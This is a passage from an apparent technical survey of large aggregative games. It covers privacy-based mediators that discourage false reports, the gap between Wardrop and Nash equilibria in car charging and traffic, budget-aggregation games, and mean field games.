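Nearly all of the total comes from $\zeta$ and $E$, and both can be made much smaller. The theorem of Liu, Oudjane and Wan guarantees a better equilibrium when there are few aggregates, with $\zeta$ below 0.0007 here. Random draws are unnecessary if the computer returns a corner solution of the linear program. At a corner, the number of nonzero probabilities is at most the number of binding constraints. There is one such constraint for each player and at most one for each aggregate, since an aggregate cannot be at both ends of its allowed range. Every player needs at least one nonzero probability, so at most $d$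 players mix. Giving each of them any action on their list changes the aggregate by at most $d\gamma$. With both changes, $\varepsilon$ falls to about 0.0053, mostly from the grid.

### Why more aggregates take so much longer

The grid accounts for most of the computation. If each aggregate lies between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.001$, the algorithm solves a thousand linear programs for one aggregate, a million for two and a billion for three. Each program remains manageable, but their number grows exponentially with $d$. Cummings and colleagues note that their running time for anonymous games essentially matches the best known.

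A method with the same error and a running time polynomial in $d$ is unlikely to exist. Any polymatrix game becomes an aggregative game with $d = nm$ if the aggregate lists each player's payoff from each action. The error bound above grows only slightly with $d$, so such a method would quickly find pure approximate equilibria of large polymatrix games. Goldberg and Katzman proved that this problem is PPAD-complete.

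### Players who may lie

An algorithm that computes aggregative best responses needs everyone's payoff function as input. A navigation app lacks information about how much each driver minds a long trip, and a driver may mislead it to get a better route. A player's type is the private information that determines the player's payoffs.

A weak mediator asks players for their types and suggests an action to each. It cannot check reports, enforce suggestions or pay anyone. Players may decline to use it, lie to it or ignore its suggestions. A strong mediator can also verify types, but players may still decline to use it or ignore its suggestions. Good behaviour means using the mediator, reporting truthfully and following the suggestion.

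The aim is to make good behaviour an $\eta$-approximate ex-post equilibrium. This means that, for every possible list of types, no player can gain more than $\eta$ on average by acting differently while the others behave well. So, unlike the usual Bayesian equilibrium, it doesn't require players to share beliefs about how likely each type is.

Computing an equilibrium of the reported game and telling everyone their part in it is not always sufficient. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) gives a counterexample. Each person chooses between the beach and the mountains. Their payoff is 10 times the share of the others who choose the same place if they prefer that place, and 5 times that share if they don't. Everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium whatever people prefer, and so is everyone going to the mountains.

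Suppose 500 people prefer the beach and 501 prefer the mountains, and the mediator sends everyone to the place that fewer people prefer. Everyone goes to the beach, and each person who prefers the mountains gets 5. If one of them claims to prefer the beach, the majority reverses, everyone goes to the mountains, and the person who lied gets 10. Yet one person's choice of destination changes anyone else's payoff by at most 0.01.

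Few designers would choose this rule, but Kearns and colleagues point out that the problem is general. Choosing the best equilibrium by some criterion is an optimisation problem, and a tiny change in the data can completely change the solution. A player's small influence on payoffs limits what they can do within an equilibrium, but the mediator also has to limit each player's influence on which equilibrium it picks.

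### Privacy as a limit on influence

Kearns and colleagues adapted a condition from data protection for this purpose. Let $t$ and $t'$ be two lists of reports that differ only in player $i$'s report, and let $M(t)_{-i}$ be the suggestions that the mediator makes to everyone except $i$. The mediator is jointly differentially private, with parameters $\rho$ and $q$, if

$$P\big(M(t)_{-i} \in B\big) \;\le\; e^{\rho}\, P\big(M(t')_{-i} \in B\big) + q$$

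for every player $i$, every such pair of lists and every set $B$ of possible suggestions. With $\rho = 0.01$ and $q = 0$, one report can change the probability of any pattern of advice to the others by only about one percent of its value. In the beach example, a single lie changes the probability that everyone else goes to the mountains from 0 to 1.

Ordinary differential privacy applies the same limit to all suggestions, including player $i$'s own. This is too strict here, because good advice to a player has to depend on that player's type.

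Rogers and Roth, in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013), showed that a private mediator that computes pure approximate Nash equilibria gives players almost no reason to lie. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the mediator finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the reported game with probability at least $1 - \beta$. Let $b_i(x_{-i})$ be the most that player $i$ could get when the others play $x_{-i}$. Write $E_t$ for an average over the mediator's random choices after true reports and $E_{t'}$ for the same average after $i$ lies. Then

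$$
\begin{aligned}
E_t[u_i(x)] &\ge E_t[b_i(x_{-i})] - \varepsilon - \beta && \text{because } x \text{ is usually an } \varepsilon\text{-Nash equilibrium,}\\
&\ge E_{t'}[b_i(x_{-i})] - \rho - q - \varepsilon - \beta && \text{by joint differential privacy.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The average in the last line is at least what the liar can get by using the false advice in any way. So a player who lies gains at most $\varepsilon + \beta + \rho + q$, whatever action they then take. The same argument applies to a player who declines to use the mediator.

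The argument fails if the mediator instead computes a correlated equilibrium, where the advice to different players may be correlated and no player gains by departing from their own advice, given what it reveals. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, give an example with two people. The first does not care what happens. The second gets 0.5 for going to the beach. If the second is sociable, they also get 1 for being in the same place as the first; if antisocial, they get 1 for being in a different place.

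The mediator sends the first person to the beach or the mountains at random. It sends the second person to the beach if they report being sociable, and wherever the first person is not if they report being antisocial. A sociable second person who reports truthfully gets an average payoff of 1. If they instead claim to be antisocial and do the opposite of what the mediator suggests, they always join the first person, and their average payoff rises to 1.25. The mediator is perfectly private because its advice to the first person never depends on the second person's report, but its advice to the liar reveals where the first person is. In a pure Nash equilibrium, this information can raise a player's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$, because the suggested action is already nearly the best reply to what the others do.

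For this reason, Kearns and colleagues obtain only strong mediators for large games in general, where they compute correlated equilibria. They obtain weak mediators for congestion games by simulating drivers who take turns switching to better routes, based on noisy counts of the cars on each road. After a driver switches, many others must switch before that driver can gain much by switching again. Each driver therefore switches only a few times, so a little noise can hide any one driver's type.

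### A private search over the grid

Cummings and colleagues extended weak mediators to games with several aggregates by adding noise to the two steps of their method that use the players' types.

The first of these steps searches for a grid point. The algorithm tests the grid points in turn, adding random noise to both the test score and the passing threshold, and outputs only the first point that passes. Because it reveals a single success, the noise it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of grid points, and therefore in proportion to $d$.

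The algorithm then solves the linear program at that point in rounds. In each round it announces a constraint that the current strategies badly violate, chosen partly at random, and shifts each player's probabilities towards listed actions that reduce the violation. A player's final strategy depends only on the public announcements and the player's own type. So if the announcements reveal little about any one player, the advice to all the other players also reveals little about that player.

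More privacy means more noise and a worse equilibrium. For fixed $d$, and leaving out logarithms, the noise adds an error of order $\gamma\sqrt{n/\rho}$, while a lie can gain an amount of order $\rho$. The two are equal when $\rho = (\gamma\sqrt{n})^{2/3}$. With the dependence on $d$ included, good behaviour is an approximate ex-post equilibrium with an error, beyond the $\zeta$ of the starting equilibrium, of order

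$$\sqrt{d}\,\big(\gamma\sqrt{n}\big)^{2/3}.$$

When $\gamma = 1/n$, this is $\sqrt{d}/n^{1/3}$. In general it tends to zero only if $\gamma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ by enough to outweigh the logarithms. Azrieli and Shmaya's bound, which supplies $\zeta$, needs the same condition.

With a single aggregate, Cummings and colleagues make SummNash private instead. The noise then adds an error of order only $\gamma/\rho$, which equals $\rho$ when $\rho = \sqrt{\gamma}$. The bound is then of order $\sqrt{\gamma}$, again up to logarithms, so $\gamma$ no longer has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a million players and $\gamma = 1/n$, these rates are 0.01 for the grid method with one aggregate and 0.001 for private SummNash. Ordinary SummNash, which has direct access to everyone's preferences, achieves about 0.000003.

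The private rates omit large constants and logarithmic factors. With a trillion players, two actions and one aggregate, the constants stated for the grid method give a bound of about 7, although payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1. A tighter condition in the proof would reduce the bound to about 0.1. But for a million players, even the tighter condition gives a bound that every profile satisfies. The theorem shows how the incentive to lie shrinks as the population grows, but it gives little information about populations of ordinary size.

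### A market maker who gives advice

Cummings and colleagues apply the method to a market with $d$ goods. Each trader buys one unit, sells one unit or does nothing in each good, and a market maker sets the prices. Let $I$ be the number of buyers of a good minus the number of sellers. Its price is

$$\text{price} = \frac12 + \frac{I}{\lambda},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The aggregate for each good is $I/\lambda$. A trader who enters or leaves the market changes it by $1/\lambda$, which the paper takes as the influence $\gamma$. A seller who becomes a buyer changes it by twice as much, but the payoffs, which the paper divides by $2d$ to keep them between $-1$ and 1, have $L = \tfrac12$. The product $L\gamma$ is therefore still at most $1/\lambda$.

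If buyers outnumber sellers, the market maker has to supply the missing units. In the worst case each costs 1 to obtain, and the loss is

$$I\left(1 - \frac12 - \frac{I}{\lambda}\right) = I\left(\frac12 - \frac{I}{\lambda}\right).$$

This is largest at $I = \lambda/4$, where it equals $\lambda/16$. An excess of sellers gives the same limit.

With a million traders and $\lambda = 10{,}000$, influence is 0.0001, and the market maker can lose at most 625 on each good, when buyers outnumber sellers by 2,500 and the price is 0.75. Suppose the traders' values for a good are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, and the traders take the price as given, buying if they value the good above the price and selling if they value it below. The price then settles at about 0.70, with 1,994 more buyers than sellers, and the market maker could lose about 599.

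The market maker wants a small $\lambda$ to limit this loss, but truthful reporting requires a large one. The table shows the trade-off for a million traders and two goods. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

| $\lambda$ | Influence | Largest loss per good | Order of the possible gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 62.5 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 625 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 6,250 | 0.08 |
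| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 62,500 | 0.016 |

Because of the scaling, a gain of 0.08 in the last column corresponds to 0.32 in money, where no good costs more than 1. So at $\lambda = 10{,}000$ a trader has almost no power over the price, but the theorem does not rule out a substantial gain from lying to the mediator. As the market grows, $\lambda$ has to grow slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, and the largest loss grows at the same rate but still becomes negligible per trader. For a single good, private SummNash gives a gain of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, or 0.01 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$.

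### Mediators for every large game

Cummings and colleagues left open whether a weak mediator exists for every large game, with or without a common aggregate, and the question still appears to be open. A private algorithm for computing approximate Nash equilibria in all such games would answer it, even if it were impractically slow. Another kind of mediator, perhaps one that uses no randomness, might also answer it.

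Such a mediator could not always produce an exact equilibrium. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, one person has a favourite destination but slightly dislikes company, and a second person slightly prefers to be wherever the first one is. In the only exact equilibrium, the first person goes to their favourite destination and the second follows. The first person can therefore send the second elsewhere by misreporting their favourite to the mediator.

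Kearns and colleagues also prove that no private algorithm can find equilibria with an error much below $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ in all two-action games where one player's influence on another's payoff is of order $1/n$. They build games whose equilibria reveal roughly how many members of various groups share a secret trait. An observer with enough accurate counts of overlapping groups could work out who has the trait, so a private algorithm must leave some error.

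This lower bound tends to zero as $n$ grows, so it does not rule out a mediator whose error also vanishes. Running time is a more serious obstacle, because a fast mediator that suggested pure approximate equilibria in every large game would solve the problem that Goldberg and Katzman proved PPAD-complete.

### Without a central mediator

All these mediators collect everyone's reports in one place. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, 2025) has no central collector. Its agents cooperate to minimise a total cost, so the solution need not be an equilibrium, but each agent may still lie for private benefit. In the paper's example, an algorithm schedules charging for two owners of electric cars. One owner wants to charge after midnight and falsely reports that household demand will be low before midnight and high afterwards. The algorithm moves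 the other car's charging to before midnight, so the liar pays a lower price after midnight.

The agents in their algorithm exchange noisy messages with neighbours and gradually reduce both the noise and the size of their adjustments. This keeps the gain from lying below a fixed bound however long the algorithm runs. In earlier work on cooperative problems, the guarantee became worthless as the number of steps grew. However, stronger protection against lying makes the new algorithm converge more slowly.

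Other recent work aims to hide preferences from anyone who reads the messages, and assumes that the players follow the algorithm. *Differentially Private Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Time-Varying Digraphs* (2025) covers aggregative games in which the communication links change over time and may be one-way. Its algorithm converges to an exact equilibrium with probability one, while the total privacy loss stays finite.

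Meng and Ma (2026), in *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games*, use random rounding instead of added noise. A player whose estimate of the aggregate is 3.2 sends 3 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, so the message is right on average. Earlier schemes of this type protected each message, but the protection could disappear as the number of messages grew without limit. Meng and Ma also randomise when players send messages, and prove that with suitable settings some protection lasts indefinitely.

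Exact convergence and lasting privacy seem to conflict, since the equilibrium depends on the players' preferences. Meng and Ma avoid the conflict with a definition of privacy that requires two cost functions to be indistinguishable to an observer only if they lead to the same behaviour near the equilibrium. Their definition therefore does not protect differences in preferences that would move the equilibrium. The mediator of Cummings, Kearns and colleagues protects any change in a player's type, but produces only an approximate equilibrium.

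Differential privacy can also understate how much an observer learns when players' preferences are correlated. If relatives tend to have similar preferences, messages from one reveal something about the others. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games*, construct correlated preferences for which more information leaks than the differential privacy limit suggests. They propose a measure that accounts for the distribution of preferences, and prove that it gives tighter guarantees when that distribution is known. Their criticism does not affect the use of privacy to encourage truthful reports, because a player who lies changes only one report, however closely the true preferences are correlated.

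## 2017 to 2026: continuous choices in power grids and traffic

Most players so far have chosen from a short list of actions. The owner of an electric car instead chooses how much power the car draws in each hour of the day. This schedule is a list of 24 quantities. The aggregate is the average schedule of all the cars, and it helps set the price in each hour. Papers on such games usually use costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed.

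### Schedules under a shared limit

Dario Paccagnan, Basilio Gentile and colleagues analyse games of this kind in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*. The players' schedules may have to satisfy a common constraint, such as the capacity of a transformer. A player then considers only alternatives that respect the constraint, given what the others do. Let $R$ be the greatest length of any schedule, where length and distance now mean the ordinary straight-line kind. Every Wardrop equilibrium is then an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with

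$$\varepsilon = \frac{2RL}{n}.$$

This is the case of Lemma 2 mentioned earlier, with $\eta = 0$ and $\gamma = 2R/n$. The constraint does not affect the proof, because both kinds of equilibrium allow a player the same alternatives. The result needs one $R$ and one $L$ that hold for all players and population sizes. The paper uses convexity to show that equilibria exist and to compute them, but this result does not need it.

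A shared constraint can weaken the equilibrium guarantee. Suppose 100 car owners each want one unit of charge, each has a loss equal to the square of their shortfall, and the transformer can supply only 50 units. If 50 owners take a full unit and the rest take nothing, the result is an exact Nash equilibrium, because those with nothing cannot add charge without overloading the transformer. Any other way of sharing out the 50 units is also an equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues concentrate on variational equilibria, in which every player faces the same price for using the scarce capacity. Here that price is 1 per unit, and each owner takes half a unit.

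Wardrop equilibria appeal to engineers partly because they are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. In both of the paper's applications (car charging and route choice), the conditions for a Wardrop equilibrium, unlike those for a Nash equilibrium, are also the conditions for minimising a single function, so standard optimisation methods apply.

### Small gains and distant strategies

As noted earlier, a small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee that play is close to an exact equilibrium, and with schedules the distance can be large. Suppose an even number $n$ of cars each need one unit of charge and can divide it between two hours. The price in each hour equals the average amount that the cars draw in it. Car $i$ draws $x_i$ in the first hour and $1 - x_i$ in the second. If $s$ is the average of the $x_i$, its bill is

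$$x_i s + (1 - x_i)(1 - s).$$

If half the cars charge only in the first hour and half only in the second, both prices are $\tfrac12$. No car can save money by moving its charging if prices stay fixed, so the profile is a Wardrop equilibrium. A car that accounted for its own effect on prices would move a quarter of its charging to the other hour and save $1/(8n)$. With 100 cars, it would save 0.00125 on a bill of 0.50, or 0.25%.

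Yet the game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which every car draws half a unit in each hour. To see why, note that car $i$'s bill changes with $x_i$ at the rate

$$2s - 1 + \frac{2x_i - 1}{n}.$$

This rate is higher for a car with a higher $x_i$. If two cars chose different amounts, either the one with more could save by drawing less in the first hour or the one with less could save by drawing more. All cars must therefore choose the same $x_i$, and $\tfrac12$ is the only common choice that no car can save by changing. In the Wardrop equilibrium above, each car has half of its charge in the wrong hour, regardless of the number of cars.

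The total demand in each hour is still right, which may be all that a grid operator cares about. In other games the aggregate is wrong too. Suppose $n$ flats split a heating bill equally. Household $i$ wastes an amount of heat $x_i$ between 0 and 1, which benefits nobody, and every household pays the average, $S(x)$. Households that treat the average as fixed have no reason to waste less, so maximum waste by all of them is a Wardrop equilibrium. Each then pays 1, and a household that stopped wasting heat would save only $1/n$. But stopping always saves something, whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to waste heat and everyone to pay 0. With a thousand flats, maximum waste is a 0.001-Nash equilibrium, yet it is as far from the exact equilibrium as a profile can be.

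### Strong monotonicity

To bound the distance between strategies, Paccagnan and colleagues need costs that curve upwards enough. Let $F_N(x)$ list the rates at which each player's cost changes with their own action, and let $F_W(x)$ list the same rates with the aggregate held fixed. A list of this kind, $F$, is strongly monotone with constant $\alpha > 0$ if

$$(F(x) - F(y)) \cdot (x - y) \ge \alpha \|x - y\|^2 \quad \text{for all profiles } x \text{ and } y.$$

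For one player choosing one quantity, this means the slope of the cost curve rises by at least $\alpha$ per unit. The curve is then shaped like a bowl, and the cost rises faster the further the player moves from the bottom. With many players, the condition also applies to their joint movements.

If $F_N$ or $F_W$ is strongly monotone, a variational Nash equilibrium $x_N$ and a variational Wardrop equilibrium $x_W$ satisfy

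$$\|x_N - x_W\| \le \frac{L}{\alpha\sqrt{n}}.$$

The proof is short. Take the case where $F_N$ is strongly monotone. At a variational equilibrium, small moves towards another permitted profile do not lower costs, so $F_W(x_W) \cdot (x_N - x_W) \ge 0$ and $F_N(x_N) \cdot (x_W - x_N) \ge 0$. Combining these with strong monotonicity gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\alpha\|x_N - x_W\|^2 &\le (F_N(x_W) - F_N(x_N)) \cdot (x_W - x_N)\\
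&\le (F_N(x_W) - F_W(x_W)) \cdot (x_W - x_N).
\end{aligned}
$$

The lists $F_N$ and $F_W$ differ only by each player's own effect on the aggregate, which contributes at most $L/n$ per player. The difference over all $n$ players has length at most $L/\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by $\alpha\|x_N - x_W\|$ gives the bound.

The distance covers all the players' actions together, so the root-mean-square distance per player is at most $L/(\alpha n)$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. But $\alpha$ may shrink as the population grows. In the two-hour game, $F_W$ is not strongly monotone, while $F_N$ is strongly monotone with $\alpha = 2/n$. Since $L = 1$, the bound on the total distance is $\sqrt{n}/2$, which equals the distance between the two equilibria described above.

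This changes if each owner has even a mild preference for a particular value of $x_i$, and loses $0.05$ times the squared distance from it. $F_W$ is then strongly monotone with $\alpha = 0.1$ for every $n$, and the root-mean-square distance per car is at most 0.1 with 100 cars and 0.001 with 10,000.

Without such preferences, when each cost is simply price times quantity, a weaker result holds. If the prices, as a function of the average schedule, are strongly monotone with constant $\alpha$, the average schedules of the two equilibria differ by at most $\sqrt{2RL/(\alpha n)}$. This covers the two-hour game, where the individual schedules are far apart but the averages agree, but not the heating bill, which charges households for the average rather than their own use.

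Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte had proved a similar bound for routing games in 1985. Paccagnan and colleagues knew of no other work that bounded the distance between the two equilibria, although several papers had shown that this distance tends to zero. Haurie and Marcotte let the population grow by adding identical copies of the original players, as Postlewaite and Roberts did in one of their two cases for exchange economies. The 2017 bounds allow the new players to differ from the old ones, as long as the same constants apply to them.

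### Charging cars and crossing Oldenburg

Paccagnan and colleagues tested the bounds in two simulations. In the charging study, each car needs between 0.5 and 1.5 units of energy and can charge only during a randomly chosen part of the day. The price is 0.15 times the square root of total demand as a share of capacity. With 100 cars, a limit of 0.55 kilowatts on average charging takes effect in the middle of the night. As the number of cars $n$ grows, the distance between the average Nash and Wardrop schedules falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and is well below the theoretical bound.

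The bound on gains is also very loose here. If total demand stays between half and all of capacity, the paper's formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.11$ for 100 cars, while the average car's entire bill is 0.11 to 0.15. Most of the excess comes from $R$, which allows for a car that charges at the highest rate, 5 units, in all 24 periods. No car requires more than 1.5 units, and no owner would pay for more than the car requires. Replacing $R$ with this limit lowers the bound to 0.0004, less than half a percent of the average bill.

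The traffic study uses a map of part of Oldenburg in Germany, with 175 junctions and 213 roads. Sixty drivers have random origins and destinations, and each chooses the probabilities of using the various roads. Their costs include a penalty for leaving a preferred route, which makes $F_W$ strongly monotone, so the bound on individual strategies applies. Paccagnan and colleagues also tested a limit of 3% of the drivers on one road. Without the limit, 10% used the road and queued for 7.28 minutes. The limit cut the queue to 1.42 minutes but lengthened the queues on the alternative route.

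However, the printed settings cannot produce these queues. Under those settings, a road can carry about one car every four seconds for two hours, or roughly 1,700 cars, but the study has only 60. The simulation must have used other values, so its figures are best read as illustrating how a limit moves congestion elsewhere.

### When the limit is uncertain

A grid operator may not know exactly how much strain each car puts on the network. *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the players' schedules to respect a shared limit under every possible value of the limit's uncertain coefficients. In a robust Wardrop equilibrium, each player takes prices as given and chooses the cheapest schedule that meets this requirement.

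The requirement stands for infinitely many constraints, one for each possible set of coefficients. If the uncertainty is described by linear inequalities, linear programming replaces these with a finite number of constraints and some extra variables. If each coefficient has its own range and charging cannot be negative, the worst case has every coefficient at the top of its range.

Peng and colleagues assume that each player's own cost curves upwards with constant $\alpha$, and that prices are strongly monotone with constant $\beta$ and have Lipschitz constant $L_q$. Players exchange messages only with their neighbours in a connected network. Each keeps an estimate of the average schedule, mixes it with the neighbours' estimates and adds any change in their own schedule. With a small enough step size, the process converges to a robust Wardrop equilibrium, though the proof gives no rate. This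 equilibrium is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the robust game with

$$\varepsilon = 2R^2L_q\left(\sqrt{\frac{2L_q}{n(\alpha+\beta)}} + \frac1n\right).$$

Because of its square-root term, this bound shrinks only as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the term is unnecessary. The robust requirement is one more shared constraint, and a change in the average schedule changes a player's cost by at most $RL_q$ per unit. The 2017 formula with $L = RL_q$ therefore gives $\varepsilon = 2R^2L_q/n$ without assuming anything about curvature. If $R$, $L_q$ and $\alpha+\beta$ are all 1, the bound for 10,000 players is 0.0285 with the square-root term and 0.0002 without it.

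In simulations with five cars and Swedish electricity prices, wider uncertainty made charging more cautious. Peng and colleagues also report that their method is less cautious than a baseline that fixes each coefficient at the top of its range. But charging is never negative in this test, so the two approaches impose the same constraint, and the difference must have another cause. In further tests, the error shrank as the number of cars rose to 100. Those larger populations repeat the same five cars, similar to how Haurie and Marcotte enlarge a game.

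### Schedules with gaps

These methods assume that a player can choose anything between two permitted schedules. Real chargers may offer only a few power levels, and some batteries should charge without interruption. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption. They also allow a player's cost to jump as its own action changes, as with a fee for switching on a charger, if the cost at the jump is the lower one. As described earlier, they first let players split between actions and then round each player to one of them.

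The rounding error stays small because of the Shapley–Folkman lemma. Each player's possible contributions to the aggregate can be drawn as a few dots on a sheet of paper, with a rubber band stretched around them. A player who may split between choices can use any point inside the band. Adding one dot per player, in every possible combination, gives a set of totals with a rubber band of its own. By the lemma, the gaps between these totals shrink relative to the size of that band as players join. One car that draws either 0 or 1 can't draw anything in between, but the average draw of 100 such cars can be any multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1.

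Only a few players need adjusting, because players who split between actions can trade with each other. Suppose one car's split draws 0.3 at peak times and another's draws 0.6. If the first draws 0.6 more and the second 0.6 less, the total is unchanged and the second car now has a definite action, drawing nothing. Repeating such trades leaves at most one car still splitting. If the aggregate has $d$ components, any $d+1$ players who split can trade in this way, because $d+1$ directions in $d$-dimensional space always have a combination that cancels out. At most $d$ players are therefore still splitting at the end, regardless of the total number of players.

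These last players must also each choose a single action. Let $D$ be the greatest distance between two possible contributions of one player. If each of the $d$ players drew an action at random, with the proportions of the split as probabilities, the squared error in the total would average at most $dD^2$. Some combination of actions has a squared error no larger than this average, so its error in the total is at most $\sqrt{d}\,D$. Dividing by $n$ gives an error of at most $\sqrt{d}\,D/n$ in the average.

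With $\gamma = D/n$, the earlier bound of $2L(\sqrt{d}+1)\gamma$ follows. Under the Hölder condition, with constant $H$ and an exponent now written $\kappa$, it becomes

$$\varepsilon = 2H\left(\frac{(\sqrt{d}+1)D}{n}\right)^{\kappa},$$

which shrinks like $1/n^\kappa$. In the Lipschitz case, $\kappa = 1$.

Because the best rounding is hard to find, Liu and colleagues offer a second method that takes less computation. Each player independently draws an action, using the proportions of their own split as probabilities. This needs no coordination, but all $n$ players now contribute random errors, and for $\kappa \le 1$ the formula has $\sqrt{n}$ in place of $\sqrt{d}$. The result is an approximate equilibrium in mixed strategies. The table gives $\varepsilon$ for 10,000 players when $d = H = D = 1$.

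| Method | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = \tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best rounding | 0.0004 | 0.028 |
| Independent draws | 0.020 | 0.20 |

### Why the algorithm may need n³ rounds

Liu and colleagues also show how to compute the split profile in congestion games, where prices rise with use and each player pays price times quantity plus other costs. A coordinator gives each player in turn the current prices, and the player adjusts its schedule to lower its cost at those prices, with a penalty for large changes.

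Every adjustment lowers a common function, and this function has a lower limit. The squares of all the movements therefore have a bounded sum, so among $K$ rounds there must be one in which the players hardly move. They are then close to equilibrium, and nobody can gain more than an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{K}} + \frac1n.$$

Reducing the square-root term to order $1/n$ takes $K$ of order $n^3$. Every player adjusts in each round, so there can be on the order of $n^4$ adjustments in total. The guarantee applies to the best of the $K$ rounds, which need not be the last.

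The experiment uses cars with 40 kWh batteries. Owners come home between 5 and 7 in the evening and leave between 7 and 9 the next morning. They choose to charge at 3.7 or 7 kW and stay at that power until the battery reaches the required charge. All prefer the faster rate, but electricity costs more before 10 in the evening. Liu and colleagues ran 50 random cases for each population size, which doubled from 2 cars to 32,768. They measured the largest gain from switching as a share of the difference between an owner's best and worst options.

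For a fixed number of cars, this error fell over successive rounds until it reached a floor, which was lower for larger populations. After a fixed number of rounds, between 30 and 100, the error first fell as the number of cars grew and then sometimes rose, because large populations need more rounds to settle. The formula predicts both effects. For a given number of rounds $K$, its value is smallest when the number of cars $n$ is proportional to the cube root of $K$, so the population with the smallest predicted error doubles when the number of rounds increases eightfold.

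In practice, a few companies might manage charging for many households. Liu and colleagues point out that each company's range of total demand would then be nearly convex, by the same lemma, and that a game with few players is easier to solve. But each company would have to divide its total demand into a schedule for each household, which can be difficult. Each company would also be large enough to move prices, so treating prices as fixed would no longer be a good approximation.

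### Dividing a public budget

*Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* studies games in which each of $n$ citizens divides an equal share of a public budget among projects. Citizens care only about the aggregate, which is the final division of the whole budget. As in the heating bill example, a citizen who treats the aggregate as fixed is indifferent between all ways of spending their share, so every profile is a Wardrop equilibrium.

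Suppose each citizen has an ideal division of the budget, and their dissatisfaction is the sum of the differences between the actual and ideal amounts. If 10,000 citizens all want the whole budget to go to a park but all fund a library, each has the maximum dissatisfaction of 2. A single citizen who switched to the park would reduce their own dissatisfaction by only 0.0002. An approximate equilibrium therefore barely constrains where the money goes, so an exact one is worth finding.

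With these preferences, a profile is an exact equilibrium if and only if no citizen funds a project that receives more than their ideal amount. A simple algorithm finds an equilibrium by taking the projects in any order and, for each, going through the citizens from the highest ideal amount to the lowest. Each citizen adds money until the project reaches their ideal or their share runs out.

For example, suppose three citizens each allocate a third of the budget between the park and the library, and they want the park to receive 90%, 50% and 20% of the total, respectively. The first gives their entire third to the park. The second gives a sixth of the budget to the park, which brings it to one half, and their remaining sixth to the library. The third gives their entire third to the library, so each project receives half.

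Everybody spends their full share. If someone had money left at the end, every project would have reached that person's ideal amount. Those amounts add up to the whole budget, so no money could be left. With $m$ projects, the running time is of order $mn\log n$.

The paper also gives polynomial-time algorithms that find exact equilibria for several other preferences. If benefits add up across projects, citizens fund their favourite projects. If projects are useful only in combination, so that the most underfunded one limits a citizen's benefit, all equilibria lead to the same division of the budget. Earlier work had left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could compute this division exactly. The algorithms assume that each citizen controls an equal share of the budget. For most of these preferences, they can also handle unequal shares if, for example, a citizen with three tenths of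 the budget is replaced by three citizens with one tenth each, but the running time then grows with the number of copies.

Some combinations of preferences rule out an equilibrium. Suppose two citizens each control half the budget, and one wants the whole budget divided evenly between two projects while the other wants it concentrated on either one. If the division is even, the second citizen can gain by moving money, and if it is uneven, the first can.

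## 2006 to 2026: populations that play over time

The learning rules in earlier sections are for players who repeat the same one-period game. But in many populations, a player's choice today also changes their situation tomorrow. A car that charges this afternoon has a fuller battery tonight, and a shop that cuts its price starts the next day from the lower price. Each player has a state, such as a battery level or a price, that changes partly through the player's actions and partly at random. The aggregate is the distribution of states, and in some models also of actions, across the population. It changes over time, so players need to forecast its whole path.

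### Responding to a path

A mean field equilibrium consists of a strategy and a path of the distribution. The strategy is a best response when the path is treated as fixed, and the path results when a continuum of players all use the strategy. It is the counterpart of a Wardrop equilibrium for games played over time.

Suppose $n$ shops start with independent random prices with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Each shop may change its price once, and a random shock with mean zero then shifts the price slightly. A shop's cost is the square of the change it makes plus the square of the gap between its new price and the average new price. If a shop expects the average to be 10, its best choice is to move its price halfway to 10. When all the shops do this, the average new price is 10 apart from random variation, which matches what they expected.

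The theory goes back to Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and to *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* by Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006). Huang and colleagues look for an equilibrium with a loop in which they guess a path, solve one player's control problem against it, and work out the path that would result if everyone used that solution. The guess is an equilibrium if the resulting path is the same as the guess. They prove that exactly one equilibrium exists if the loop always brings two different guesses closer together. The shops meet this condition because a forecast of $s$ leads to an average of $(10+s)/2$, which halves any error. The drivers on two roads do not, because they all take one road if the forecast is just below one third and the other if it is just above.

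### Why the error is of order 1/√n

Huang and colleagues then let $n$ players use the equilibrium strategy and ask how much one of them could gain by deviating. A player's state drifts at a rate that depends on their own state and action and on the average effect of everyone's states, and it is also subject to independent random shocks. Other players' actions matter only through their states. Over a fixed time $T$, this gain is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. If there are several types of player, the bound also includes the gap between the actual share of each type and the share assumed in the forecast.

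The proof gives each player an imaginary twin, who has the same starting state and shocks but lives in a population that follows the forecast exactly.

1. The twins are independent of one another, so averages over $n$ of them differ from the forecast by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.
2. The real players respond to the actual distribution, which moves them away from their twins. This changes the distribution further, so the gap feeds on itself.
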